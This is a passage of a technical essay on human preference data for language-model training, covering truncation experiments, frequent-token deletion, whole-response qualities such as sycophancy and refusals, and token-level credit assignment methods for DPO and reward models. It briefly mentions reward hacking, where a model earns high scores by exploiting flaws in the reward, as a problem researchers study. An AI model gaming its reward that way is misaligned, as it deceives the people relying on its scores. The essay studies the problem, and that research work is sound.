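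Qi and colleagues also found that the next-token predictions of a DPO-trained model and its reference model differed most at the start of a response and grew closer as it went on. They then had the DPO model write the opening and the reference model write the rest. For a given amount of drift from the reference model, these hybrid responses received higher rewards than responses from a blend of the two models.

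They conclude from all this that the signal separating chosen from rejected responses is concentrated in the early tokens. They suggest that truncation removes noise from the data and so can reduce some reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. But they warn that training on the beginnings of responses might improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

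### Why an opening can predict a choice without deciding it

The experiments do not fully support that conclusion, partly because many of the labels did not come from people. A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, and Skywork mixes human ratings from HelpSteer2 with comparisons generated by models.

Models may respond more to individual words than people do. *Under the Surface* (2024) compared recorded preferences with a simple rule based on the words in each text. GPT-3's preferences correlated with the rule, but human preferences did not. The correlation for GPT-3 was strongest where the two texts differed most in wording. GPT-3 is old, but current models' preferences also differ from people's. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people judging answers to questions about academic life tended to prefer concise, informal ones, while GPT-5.1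 preferred longer, more formal ones.

A more basic difficulty is that the beginning and end of a response tend to be good or bad together. A writer who understands the question in the first sentence will probably still understand it in the last. Suppose a rater cares equally about both halves and picks the response with the higher total quality. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one response's lead over the other in the first half and its lead in the second. If both leads follow a normal distribution with the same spread and an average of zero, the response with the better first half wins with probability

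$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The first half alone could predict 75% of choices when the halves are unrelated, 83% when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.8, even though the rater gave it no special weight. The second half would predict just as well in this example, so one control would be to train on the last half of each response and compare. Qi and colleagues kept only beginnings, so their results don't show whether the signal is concentrated at the start or repeated throughout.

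The SHP experiment doesn't remove this difficulty. It is evidence against attributing the truncation results to the way language models generate text, but people who write good openings also tend to write good endings. Raters tend to skip later text, which gives some independent reason to expect openings to count for more, but the truncation results alone don't show that they do.

The proportional cuts also preserve a cue from the whole response, its relative length. If one answer is twice as long as the other, its first 40% is also twice as long. A fixed limit removes most of that difference. *FACES* (2026), on emotional-support conversations, uses fixed limits, showing a model judge at most the first 30, 25 or 15 words of each reply it compares.

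Accuracy within individual categories also changed erratically, which the totals in the table don't show. On Skywork, accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 81% with complete responses to 73% at half length, 70% at 40% length and 59% at a third. The total held steady because accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% with complete responses to 81% at 40% length. On RLHFlow, accuracy on reasoning rose from 60% to 84% at half length. Deleting text cannot add information about the label, so this 24-point gain must have another cause. The later text might have contained cues that misled the reward model, as Qi and colleagues suggest when they describe truncation as removing noise. Or one training run may have gone better than another. The paper gives no error ranges that would help to decide between these explanations.

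On UltraFeedback, three of the four category scores rose at half length and the fourth fell by 1.5 points, yet the reported total fell. A half-point difference between such totals is poor evidence that endings are useless or harmful.

The DPO results have another explanation that doesn't involve raters. If training makes a direct answer more likely than an evasive one, the change may happen within the first few words, and the untrained model can continue from there. The success of the hybrid responses fits this explanation well and suggests that the opening is an efficient place to steer a model, whichever part of the text the labels reflect.

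### Deleting the most frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues, whose count of frequent tokens in HH-RLHF came up earlier, deleted tokens by type rather than by position, which does not leave ordinary prose. They made three versions of each response in a held-out sample of HH-RLHF: one without the frequent tokens, one with only the frequent tokens, and one with the same number of tokens removed at random. In the Australian pair, deleting the frequent tokens would leave something like "capital Australia Canberra not Sydney" and "capital Australia Sydney course". Keeping only those tokens would leave two nearly identical strings of articles, prepositions and punctuation.

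Saini and colleagues scored these fragments with PairRM, an existing reward model that they did not train further, rather than showing them to new raters. They then checked whether PairRM's ranking matched the choice a human had made between the complete responses.

| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with the human label | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | 67.8% | 17.8 |
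| Frequent tokens deleted | 61.4% | 11.4 |
| Same number of tokens deleted at random | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 1.7 |

PairRM kept about 64% of its advantage over guessing without the frequent tokens, and about 10% with only those tokens. Any deletion leaves a shorter and less coherent text, so the random deletions serve as a control. They reduced PairRM's advantage more than deleting the frequent tokens did, which is good evidence that the rarer tokens contain more of the information PairRM can use.

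PairRM's near-random score on frequent tokens is a lower bound on the information in them, because PairRM learned from normal text and a string such as "the of is ," is nothing like it. A person might be able to use more of that information. A simple count of the frequent tokens would reveal roughly how long the response was, and because some of them are line breaks and the asterisks that produce bold text, it would also reveal formatting.

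A common word can still decide a choice. The frequent tokens in the paper's lists include "with", and changing it to "without" reverses an instruction to take a tablet with food. The list for Llama 3 also includes the digits 1, 2 and 3, which can change a dose. The result is an average over a dataset, so it is little guide to a single response in which the dose is wrong.

### Leaving frequent tokens out of the update

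Saini and colleagues turned the observation into a training method, Anisotropic DPO or ADPO. They count the tokens in the chosen and rejected responses of the first 4,000 training pairs and list every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3 the list has 50 types. The DPO margin then becomes

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_t w(y_t^w)\,a_t^w - \sum_t w(y_t^l)\,a_t^l\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the token's log-ratio as before, and $w$ is 0 for the listed types and 1 for everything else. The model still reads the listed tokens as context and still assigns them probabilities. They only stop contributing to the margin, and so lose their direct share of the update. Their probabilities can still change through the shared parameters.

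The method changes less for the Australian pair than it seems to, because the two responses share an opening. The method drops "The", "of" and "is" from that opening, but their contributions already cancelled. The only dropped tokens that affected the margin are the commas, the full stops and the "of" in "of course". Removing them also slightly changes the coefficient on the remaining tokens.

To test ADPO, the researchers had each model write five responses to every prompt and used another reward model, ArmoRM, to pair the best with the worst. Language models also judged the results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 53.1% with ADPO and 50.4% with standard DPO. The scores were 36.5% and 34.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, and 7.89 and 7.66 on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 3.1 points on AlpacaEval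 and 1.3 on Arena-Hard. ADPO also beat five other preference-training methods, including some that choose tokens by other rules.

The gains are modest but appear on every benchmark. The explanation for them is less certain. ADPO was very sensitive to the length of the list. With about 25 types, the AlpacaEval win rate was 48.2%, worse than standard DPO, and with about 100 it was 42.7%. If frequent tokens merely added noise, the 25-type list should have brought part of the benefit. The comparison of list lengths also uses the same benchmarks as the main results, so some of the advantage of the 50-type list may be luck.

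The random control also leaves open whether the choice of tokens matters or whether DPO simply works better with fewer terms in the sum. Masking 50 random token types gave a win rate of 50.2%, about the same as standard DPO. But Llama 3's vocabulary has well over 100,000 types, most of them rare, so 50 random ones would cover almost none of the text, while the 50 frequent types cover about 36% of it. Masking a random 36% of positions would be a fairer control.

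In these training runs, the reward model ArmoRM ranked the responses in place of a human rater. The improvement is evidence about how to learn from ArmoRM's rankings, and only indirect evidence about whether people's preferences depend on the rarer words.

### Qualities that run through a whole response

Some of the best predictors of human choices are qualities that don't belong to any particular word. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such qualities without choosing them in advance. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few recurring features, on these differences. It learned 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language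 model described each feature, and a regression estimated its effect on the choice, controlling for length.

The table shows some results from five of the seven datasets. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points, when the feature favours it rather than the other response.

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a direct, on-topic answer | Community Alignment | +36 |
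| Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit (from SHP) | +7 |

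These are large effects for such crude descriptions. On average, a predictor that used only the features reached an AUC of 0.672, and a reward model given the full text reached 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the figure applies to conversations in which a single wrong word is less likely to decide the preference.

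The features also partly match the reasons people give for their choices. Community Alignment contains written explanations for some choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features.

What raters like depends on who they are and what they are doing. Raters tend to favor jokes on Reddit but not in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users, who compare anonymous chatbots on a public site using their own questions, vote heavily against refusals, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators prefer refusals to compliance with dangerous requests. Preferences also vary within a single dataset. Most people in Community Alignment want bullet points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

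Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied individual ratings in PRISM, in which 1,396 people from many countries scored responses from 21 language models. They compared responses to the same prompt from the same person and controlled for which model had written each one. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average on the 100-point scale. The corresponding differences were 3.7 points for similarity to the prompt, 1.9 for lists and headings, and −2.1 for refusals and disclaimers. Words of caution made almost no difference.

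Model identity and display order accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all twelve measured features of the text raised this to 25.6%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and could reflect errors in particular words, unmeasured qualities or inconsistency among the raters' own judgments. When two responses came from the same model, the association with length dropped to 1.8 points, and predictions of the preferred response from the features were correct only 54.8% of the time.

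People's written comments make it more plausible that length itself matters to some of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. But Chen and colleagues also found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. People may rate a long response highly because it contains more facts, because it seems to, or both.

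Agreement with the user is another quality that can appear throughout a response. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, annotated real conversations with chatbots for a range of properties and used a regression to separate the effects of each property. People favoured responses that supported their own stance and disliked responses in which a model admitted its limits. People were also less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo and other advanced models were.

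Tone seems to matter less. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like responses sounded and found that preferred responses scored about 4% lower than rejected ones, but 3% higher for greetings.

Whether one quality dominates the choice or many each matter a little depends on the task. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored each quality as the share of pairs in which the human choice went with it minus the share in which the choice went against it. For summaries of Reddit posts, matching the intent of the original scored 0.60. If no pairs were tied, this means the summary that matched better won 80% of the time. For answers to questions about academic life, no single quality dominated. The highest score was 0.25, for addressing the core of the question, which corresponds to 62% on the same assumption.

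Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra numbers for each HH-RLHF response: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it refused. Each had a weak effect alone, but together they raised AUC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The 0.84 may be too high, because if raters were interchangeable, the 63% agreement rate for HH-RLHF would cap the AUC of any predictor at about 0.79.

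These findings are compatible with the truncation results. A refusal is a property of the whole response, but it can be recognized from a first line like "I'm sorry, but I can't". Bullet points and an informal tone usually appear early too. When a quality is present throughout a response, almost any sizeable piece is enough to detect it, so a model can predict the choice from the opening even though the opening is no more important than the rest.

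### From prediction to cause

Predicting a rater's choice from part of the text doesn't show which text the rater used. Suppose a weak chatbot begins every answer with "Great question!" and then gets its facts wrong. A model could learn to predict from those two words alone that the answer will lose. But the rater might have skipped them, and deleting them would not make the answer win.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their features affect preferences, and one of their results is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters had probably objected to off-topic answers.

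To tell whether a feature of the text causes a preference or only accompanies the cause, someone has to change that feature and ask the judge again, which is easy when the judge is a language model. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports four ways of altering the citations in a response. Three of them lowered four model judges' preference for the response by 6 to 20 percentage points, while the fourth, swapping titles and web addresses, lowered it by only 2 to 4. These results may not hold for people, because the same study found a strongly negative association between the number of citations and human judges' preferences, but not the models' preferences.

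*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled experiment on people. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, vaguer, or more sycophantic (flattering the user and agreeing too readily). It then rewrote each result to undo the change, so both responses in each pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in the chosen quality. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the preference.

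People preferred lists about as often as the reward models, which favoured the list in 89.5% of pairs. On average, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that people favour support for their own stance, but that study used real users' conversations. Here, the researchers had generated the prompts, each of which expressed an opinion, so the raters were judging support for someone else's opinion.

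The experiment also showed that recorded choices can misrepresent how much people value a feature. In a sample of Skywork pairs where only one response contained jargon, that response had won 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the jargon, people chose the response with jargon less often than in the recorded data. Jargon presumably tends to accompany other things that raters value. The preference for lists, however, was stronger in the experiment than in the recorded data. This may be partly because the instructions told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting.

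These edits changed whole responses, so they are evidence about qualities, not individual words. Smaller changes have had mixed effects. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced some words with synonyms, and human raters judged the original and altered versions of 500 examples equivalent in quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave annotators deliberately flawed answers, and the annotators rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. Raters can't base a choice on an error they miss, even if noticing it would have decided the choice. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, found that people consistently dislike invented facts, brevity and digressions, but their evidence came from existing judgements of natural responses.

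In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered answers to exploit judges' biases, including a bias towards apparent authority, and found that people and models were both vulnerable to varying degrees. This is closer to testing whether an edit changes a choice. In a small study of truncation by Rashid and colleagues, two people compared shortened summaries, but they saw each pair at only one length, so the study could not show whether shortening a pair reversed their preference.

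### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have shown raters the same pair of responses in complete, truncated and locally edited forms and recorded how often the choice changed. With existing technology, researchers could take several thousand pairs, prepare several versions of each, and randomly assign different raters to each version so that nobody judged the same pair twice.

One group of raters would have to judge the complete, unaltered pairs as a control. If two people disagree about 37% of unaltered pairs, as the agreement rate for HH-RLHF implies, then a different choice after an edit usually reflects ordinary disagreement between raters. An edit has an effect only if it raises disagreement with the original choices above 37%. To reliably detect a rise to 42%, the researchers would need about 1,500 choices in each condition.

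The truncated versions should include endings as well as beginnings, and some should cut both responses to the same number of words to remove differences in length. An answer that stops mid-sentence looks broken, which could itself affect the choice. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that all five of its model judges gave truncated answers from a dental-hygiene chatbot lower scores for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting both responses at the end of a sentence and telling raters they are reading excerpts would reduce the problem.

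For the local edits, the researchers could change the words a previous rater highlighted and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit elsewhere in the same response. They could then gradually increase the number of edits. If a few words decide most choices, the first edit to the highlighted text should reverse many of those choices, and edits elsewhere should have little effect. If raters respond to qualities found throughout the response, their choices should shift gradually as edits accumulate, wherever they are made.

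## How models divide one label among tokens, and whether they do it correctly

Asking new raters about edited responses is slow, and preference training has to adjust every token without waiting for their answers. So researchers have looked for ways to calculate each token's credit from the recorded choices, the policy and the reward model, which training already provides. Many ways of dividing the credit fit whole-response labels equally well, so every method needs an extra rule to pick one, and different rules can give the same word very different credit.

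### Credit from the policy's own probabilities

Computing DPO's implicit reward for each token in a text, $\beta a_t$, requires only the trained policy and the reference model. The original derivation of DPO treated a response as a single unit, so it gave no reason to think that these individual rewards meant anything. Rafailov and colleagues supplied a reason in *From r to Q* by deriving the same loss token by token.

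Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, and suppose that each token has a true reward $r(s_t, y_t)$. Training maximises the total reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that a policy can still expect to earn from $s$ onwards after paying the penalty. It is zero for a finished response. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

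It raises a token's probability if the token's reward plus the prospects after it exceed the prospects before it. Taking logarithms gives the implicit token reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The last two terms are a redistribution of the kind described earlier, with $V^*$ as $\Phi$. Summed over a whole response, they cancel except for $V^*$ of the prompt. That term drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, as $Z(x)$ did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. At the optimum, a token's implicit reward is therefore an advantage, meaning its own reward plus the change it causes in $V^*$.

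The earlier example shows what this rule does to credit. After "The capital of Australia is", let the reference model write "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, with scores of 1 and −1 for the two answers. The best policy gives these implicit rewards:

| $\beta$ | $V^*$ after the opening | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.95 |

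The gap is 2 in both rows, as the labels require. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, though, almost all of it is blame for "Sydney", so a reader might conclude that the rater punishes the wrong city and hardly cares about the right one. The split also depends on the reference model. If that model wrote "Canberra" only 1% of the time, the credit for "Canberra" would be 0.46 at the same $\beta$.

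A slightly negative implicit reward on an ordinary word is also no sign that anyone disliked the word. Averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, the implicit reward is negative whenever the two models differ and zero otherwise. In the first row, the average is 0.6 × 0.42 − 0.4 × 1.58, or −0.38. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the implicit rewards of chosen responses must then end up below zero on average.

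The derivation applies to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every language model is optimal for some set of token rewards. Even a badly trained model therefore has "optimal advantages" for a reward that matches nobody's preferences, so the theorem can't show that a particular model assigns credit correctly. They acknowledge that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data.

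### Splitting a reward model's score

Where there is a separate reward model, the task is to split one number among many tokens. The cheapest way uses the attention weights inside the reward model. Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed this in a method called ABC, which multiplies the response's score $R$ by each token's attention weight $\alpha_t$:

$$r_t = \alpha_t R, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

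The model already computes the attention weights when it scores a response. Because these weights are never negative, every token's credit has the same sign as the response's score, and a correct word with a large weight gets heavy blame in an answer that scores badly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *S2T-RLHF* that attention may not reflect what caused the score, a problem that also arises when researchers compare attention with gaze.

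RED, which Li, Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores the text again after each token and credits the token with the change:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

These credits can be positive or negative, and they add up to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one. But they depend on the scores of unfinished responses, which Rashid and colleagues proved are arbitrary when a model is trained only on complete responses. Each arbitrary score directly affects the credit of two neighbouring tokens.

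SCAR, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint earnings among partners. Imagine adding the parts of a response one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when each part arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

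Here $n$ is the number of parts and $v(S)$ is the score of a response that contains only the parts in $S$. The values again add up to the full score minus the score of an empty response. With 100 tokens there are about 10³⁰ subsets to score, so any practical method has to group tokens or sample a few of the orders. Most subsets are also broken text of a kind that was absent from the reward model's training data. Chen and colleagues point out that noise in the reward model's scores carries over into the credit.

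### One wrong answer, several divisions

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Australia with "It is Sydney, definitely." The only factual error is "Sydney". To keep the arithmetic short, treat the answer as three parts and ignore the punctuation. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Parts of the answer that remain | Invented score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "It is" | 0.2 |
| "Sydney" | −1.0 |
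| "definitely" | 0 |
| "It is", "Sydney" | −0.8 |
| "It is", "definitely" | 0.2 |
| "Sydney", "definitely" | −2.0 |
| All three | −1.8 |

This imaginary reward model penalises the wrong city by 1 point, and by another point if the answer sounds certain about it. It has nothing against "definitely" otherwise. The methods divide the same −1.8 as follows:

| Part | Score changes (RED) | Shapley values (SCAR) |
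|---|---|---|
| "It is" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Sydney" | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| "definitely" | −1.0 | −0.5 |

RED assigns as much blame to "definitely" as to "Sydney", because the penalty for misplaced certainty applies only once "definitely" appears. The Shapley calculation splits that penalty equally between the two words, since "Sydney" comes after "definitely" in half of the orders. If the chatbot instead wrote "It is definitely Sydney" and the same parts kept the same scores, RED's credit would change to 0 for "definitely" and −2.0 for "Sydney", while the Shapley values would stay the same.

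Both calculations are correct. The reward model does score this answer lower because of "definitely", and no fact settles how to divide the extra point among the words. But a person asked to mark the error would highlight "Sydney", and a reader could not pick out that word from RED's numbers.

### Replacing one token at a time

Another approach is to remove a single token from the finished text and see what happens to the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this with a method called Process-to-Token, or P2T. They replace the token with a padding token, which has almost no meaning inside a response, and define its influence as

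$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

where $E$ is the list of embeddings that represent the tokens inside the reward model, and $\varnothing$ marks the padding token. With the invented scores, and treating a replaced part as absent, the influences are 0.2 for "It is", −2.0 for "Sydney" and −1.0 for "definitely". They add up to −2.8 instead of −1.8, because removing either "Sydney" or "definitely" removes the penalty for misplaced certainty, so the method counts it twice.

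Doing this exactly takes one run of the reward model per token. Wu and colleagues save time with an estimate that covers all tokens at once:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The gradient is the slope of the score for small changes in the token's embedding $e_i$, and the formula extends that slope to the padding token's embedding. Swapping one word for another changes the embedding a lot, so the estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the two embeddings.

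Wu and colleagues then discard the signs. They apply the method to models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and a token's final reward is

$$r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where $R_s$ is the score of the step and $\eta$ is usually 0.5. If the invented answer were one such step, "Sydney" would get −2.36, "definitely" −2.08 and "It is" −1.86. "It is" raised the score slightly and still receives slightly more than the full penalty.

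Dividing the step scores among tokens did improve training results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, averaged 48.0% on seven benchmarks after training on final answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% when P2T divided each step's score among its tokens. But two variations make it less clear that the gain came from locating credit more accurately. Keeping the signs of the influences, which should help if the influences correctly identify harmful tokens, lowered the average to 52.6%. Replacing the padding token with the token that ends a chat turn lowered it to 50.3%, slightly worse than without division. Wu and colleagues suggest that the signed rewards were unbalanced within a step, and that the end-of-turn token affects the score because the step-scoring model associates it with a completed answer.

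The division also changes most tokens' rewards very little. In a step of 50 tokens, the average token receives 1% more than the step's score, so any benefit from giving particular tokens more credit must come from a few tokens with large shares. Shuffling the shares among the tokens in each step would test whether it matters which tokens get the large ones.

### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues think it is a mistake to divide a noisy score directly among tokens. They argue that a rater judges whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and that these are properties of sentences. Their method, S2T-RLHF, first divides the score among sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

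To estimate a sentence's influence, they replace it with several variants. For each variant they record the change in the score and the change in the sentence's embedding. A regression then finds the vector $v_i$ that best predicts score changes from embedding changes. The next step comes from the theory of bargaining. It looks for positive coefficients $b_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\, b_j, \qquad u_i b_i = 1$$

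and gives each sentence the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. Inside a sentence, a small network gives each token a share of its own. These shares also add up to one and are never negative.

When the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution to the bargaining step is $u_i = |v_i|$, so each sentence's share of the score is proportional to the size of its influence. For example, if a response scores 2 and its two sentences have influences of size 3 and 1, the first sentence gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.5.

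The size of a sentence's influence, however, doesn't show whether that influence is good or bad. If the first sentence contains a factual error and the variants that correct it score much higher, the sentence has a large influence and therefore gets the larger share of a positive score. No token in a response that scores above zero can receive blame. The small network doesn't fix this, because it is trained alongside the policy on the same whole-response scores, without labels showing which tokens mattered.

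Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the S2T policy's responses 51.5% of the time and an ABC policy's responses 38.0% of the time. They also report that, under aggressive settings, token-only division was less stable than sentence-only division early in training, which is a practical argument for coarser credit. But comparing the resulting policies doesn't show whether the credit was correct, because a policy can improve under credit that is stable but often assigned to the wrong parts of the response.

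### A classifier that learns from edits

The methods so far all start from a score for the whole response. In *TLCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) train a separate model to evaluate individual tokens. HH-RLHF has no token labels, so they use GPT-4 to get some. They give it the prompt and both responses, then have it analyze why the chosen response is better and improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible.

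A standard algorithm finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the revised one. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced become negative examples, tokens that it added become positive ones, and the rest are neutral. A classifier learns to predict these labels from the text up to and including each token. If $D$ is its estimated probability that a token is positive, the token's reward in PPO is

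$$r_t = 2D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a neutral token.

In the Australian pair, GPT-4 might change "The capital of Australia is Sydney, of course." to "The capital of Australia is Canberra, of course." This would give "Sydney" a negative label and "Canberra" a positive one, which is as precise as needed. But GPT-4 might also delete "of course", which would then get a negative label whether or not the rater minded it. GPT-4 is told which response won and has to come up with a reason, so its position is much like that of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, except that it is explaining someone else's judgement.

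Yoon and colleagues' approach avoids having to divide one number among tokens, because the token rewards don't have to add up to a set total. But the classifier also isn't trained to make the totals match the rater's choice, so the preferred response isn't guaranteed to earn the higher total. For example, a response with 100 mildly positive tokens at 0.1 each would earn 10, while a better response with 20 tokens at 0.4 each would earn 8.

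### Does the credit land on the error?

The best-known evidence that models divide the label correctly comes from Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had told an interviewer they expected a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. A correct summary mentions an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to say 250k and a management position, then coloured every token by its implicit reward.

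The colours highlighted both errors and changed little elsewhere. After the absurd salary, the model still gave reasonable values to the next words and then identified the second error. Raters had only chosen between whole summaries in this training set, without marking individual words, so the model must have learned from those choices that such details matter.

In this example, the model may have reacted to the 250k offer because it is unexpected rather than because it is false. Comparing the policy with the reference model should remove much of this effect, since both give the number a low probability, but DPO can also change the probability of a rare token by a larger factor than that of a common one. A control would replace the offer with a detail that is just as unexpected but true. Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

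They also tested this indirectly. If the implicit rewards are advantages, searching for the most probable text under a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for text with a high reward, after the penalty. Keeping five candidate continuations at each point instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 judging 256 prompts. Keeping more than five produced very long summaries that won less often. The model's probabilities are evidently a useful guide over short stretches. This requires the running totals of credit to be roughly right, but not the credit for each word.

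*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrary example. The prompt asks for 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 to be sorted in descending order, and for the first number in the sorted list. After DPO training, the implicit rewards were almost the same on every token. They were lower on some wrong tokens, such as "13", but did not reflect other differences between the answers. The paper's own method, which gives extra weight to tokens that differ between two near-identical responses, put high rewards on "descending order" and penalised the wrong tokens more clearly.

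The two models ranked whole responses in held-out pairs about equally well. DPO gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward in 72.2% of pairs, and the alternative did so in 73.6%. So two models can divide credit among tokens very differently and still predict the labels about equally well, as expected given that token rewards are not unique. A good score on held-out preferences therefore doesn't show whether a model credits the right tokens.

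*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that implicit rewards gave too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. Some of that importance may be justified, since a line break can start a list that the rater liked or separate the lines of a poem.

The direct evidence on how DPO assigns credit thus consists mostly of individual texts that researchers selected. The salary summary appeared in a paper arguing that DPO assigns credit, and the number question appeared in a paper proposing a replacement for DPO. Both examples can be accurate, but they involve different datasets, models and kinds of error, and two examples are far too few to estimate how often DPO credits the words that mattered.

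### Credit that moves during training

Zhao and colleagues measured whether the same tokens stay important during training, a test that doesn't depend on picking examples. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 pairs and recorded the implicit rewards in 200 examples at 15 points during training. Of the tokens with the largest rewards early in training, counting both positive and negative rewards, 56% were still among those with the largest rewards at the end.

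Their method, Se-DPO, tries to follow these changes. It multiplies each token's term in the DPO margin by a credit $c_t$. If the implicit rewards are noisy measurements of true ones, the credits that keep the noise in the margin to a minimum while preserving the signal satisfy

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

with $r_t$ the true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the noise. Neither is known. A small network therefore estimates the credit from the size of the implicit reward and from the reference model's entropy, a measure of how many different next tokens it considers plausible. The network recalculates the credits at every step, and within each response they average 1.

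In a separate run of Se-DPO, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by learned credit early in training were still there at the end. Two unrelated rankings would share 20%, so the early ranking predicted the final one better than chance, but not by much. For DPO's own implicit rewards, the figure was 56%.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the change as settling. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so the first differences are mostly noise, and the ranking becomes steadier later. But a steady ranking isn't necessarily correct. In the paper's main experiments, the learning rate falls towards zero by the end, and if the measured runs followed the same schedule, any ranking would have stopped changing. A better test of whether the credit reflects something in the data would be to train the same model twice, with the pairs in a different order each time, and compare the final rankings.

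Implicit rewards varied more between later checkpoints at tokens where the reference model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between entropy and variation. Some large implicit rewards at those tokens are therefore likely to be noise. Se-DPO tries to correct for this, but it still uses the size of the implicit reward as a proxy for the true reward, so a token can gain credit because training has already changed its probability.

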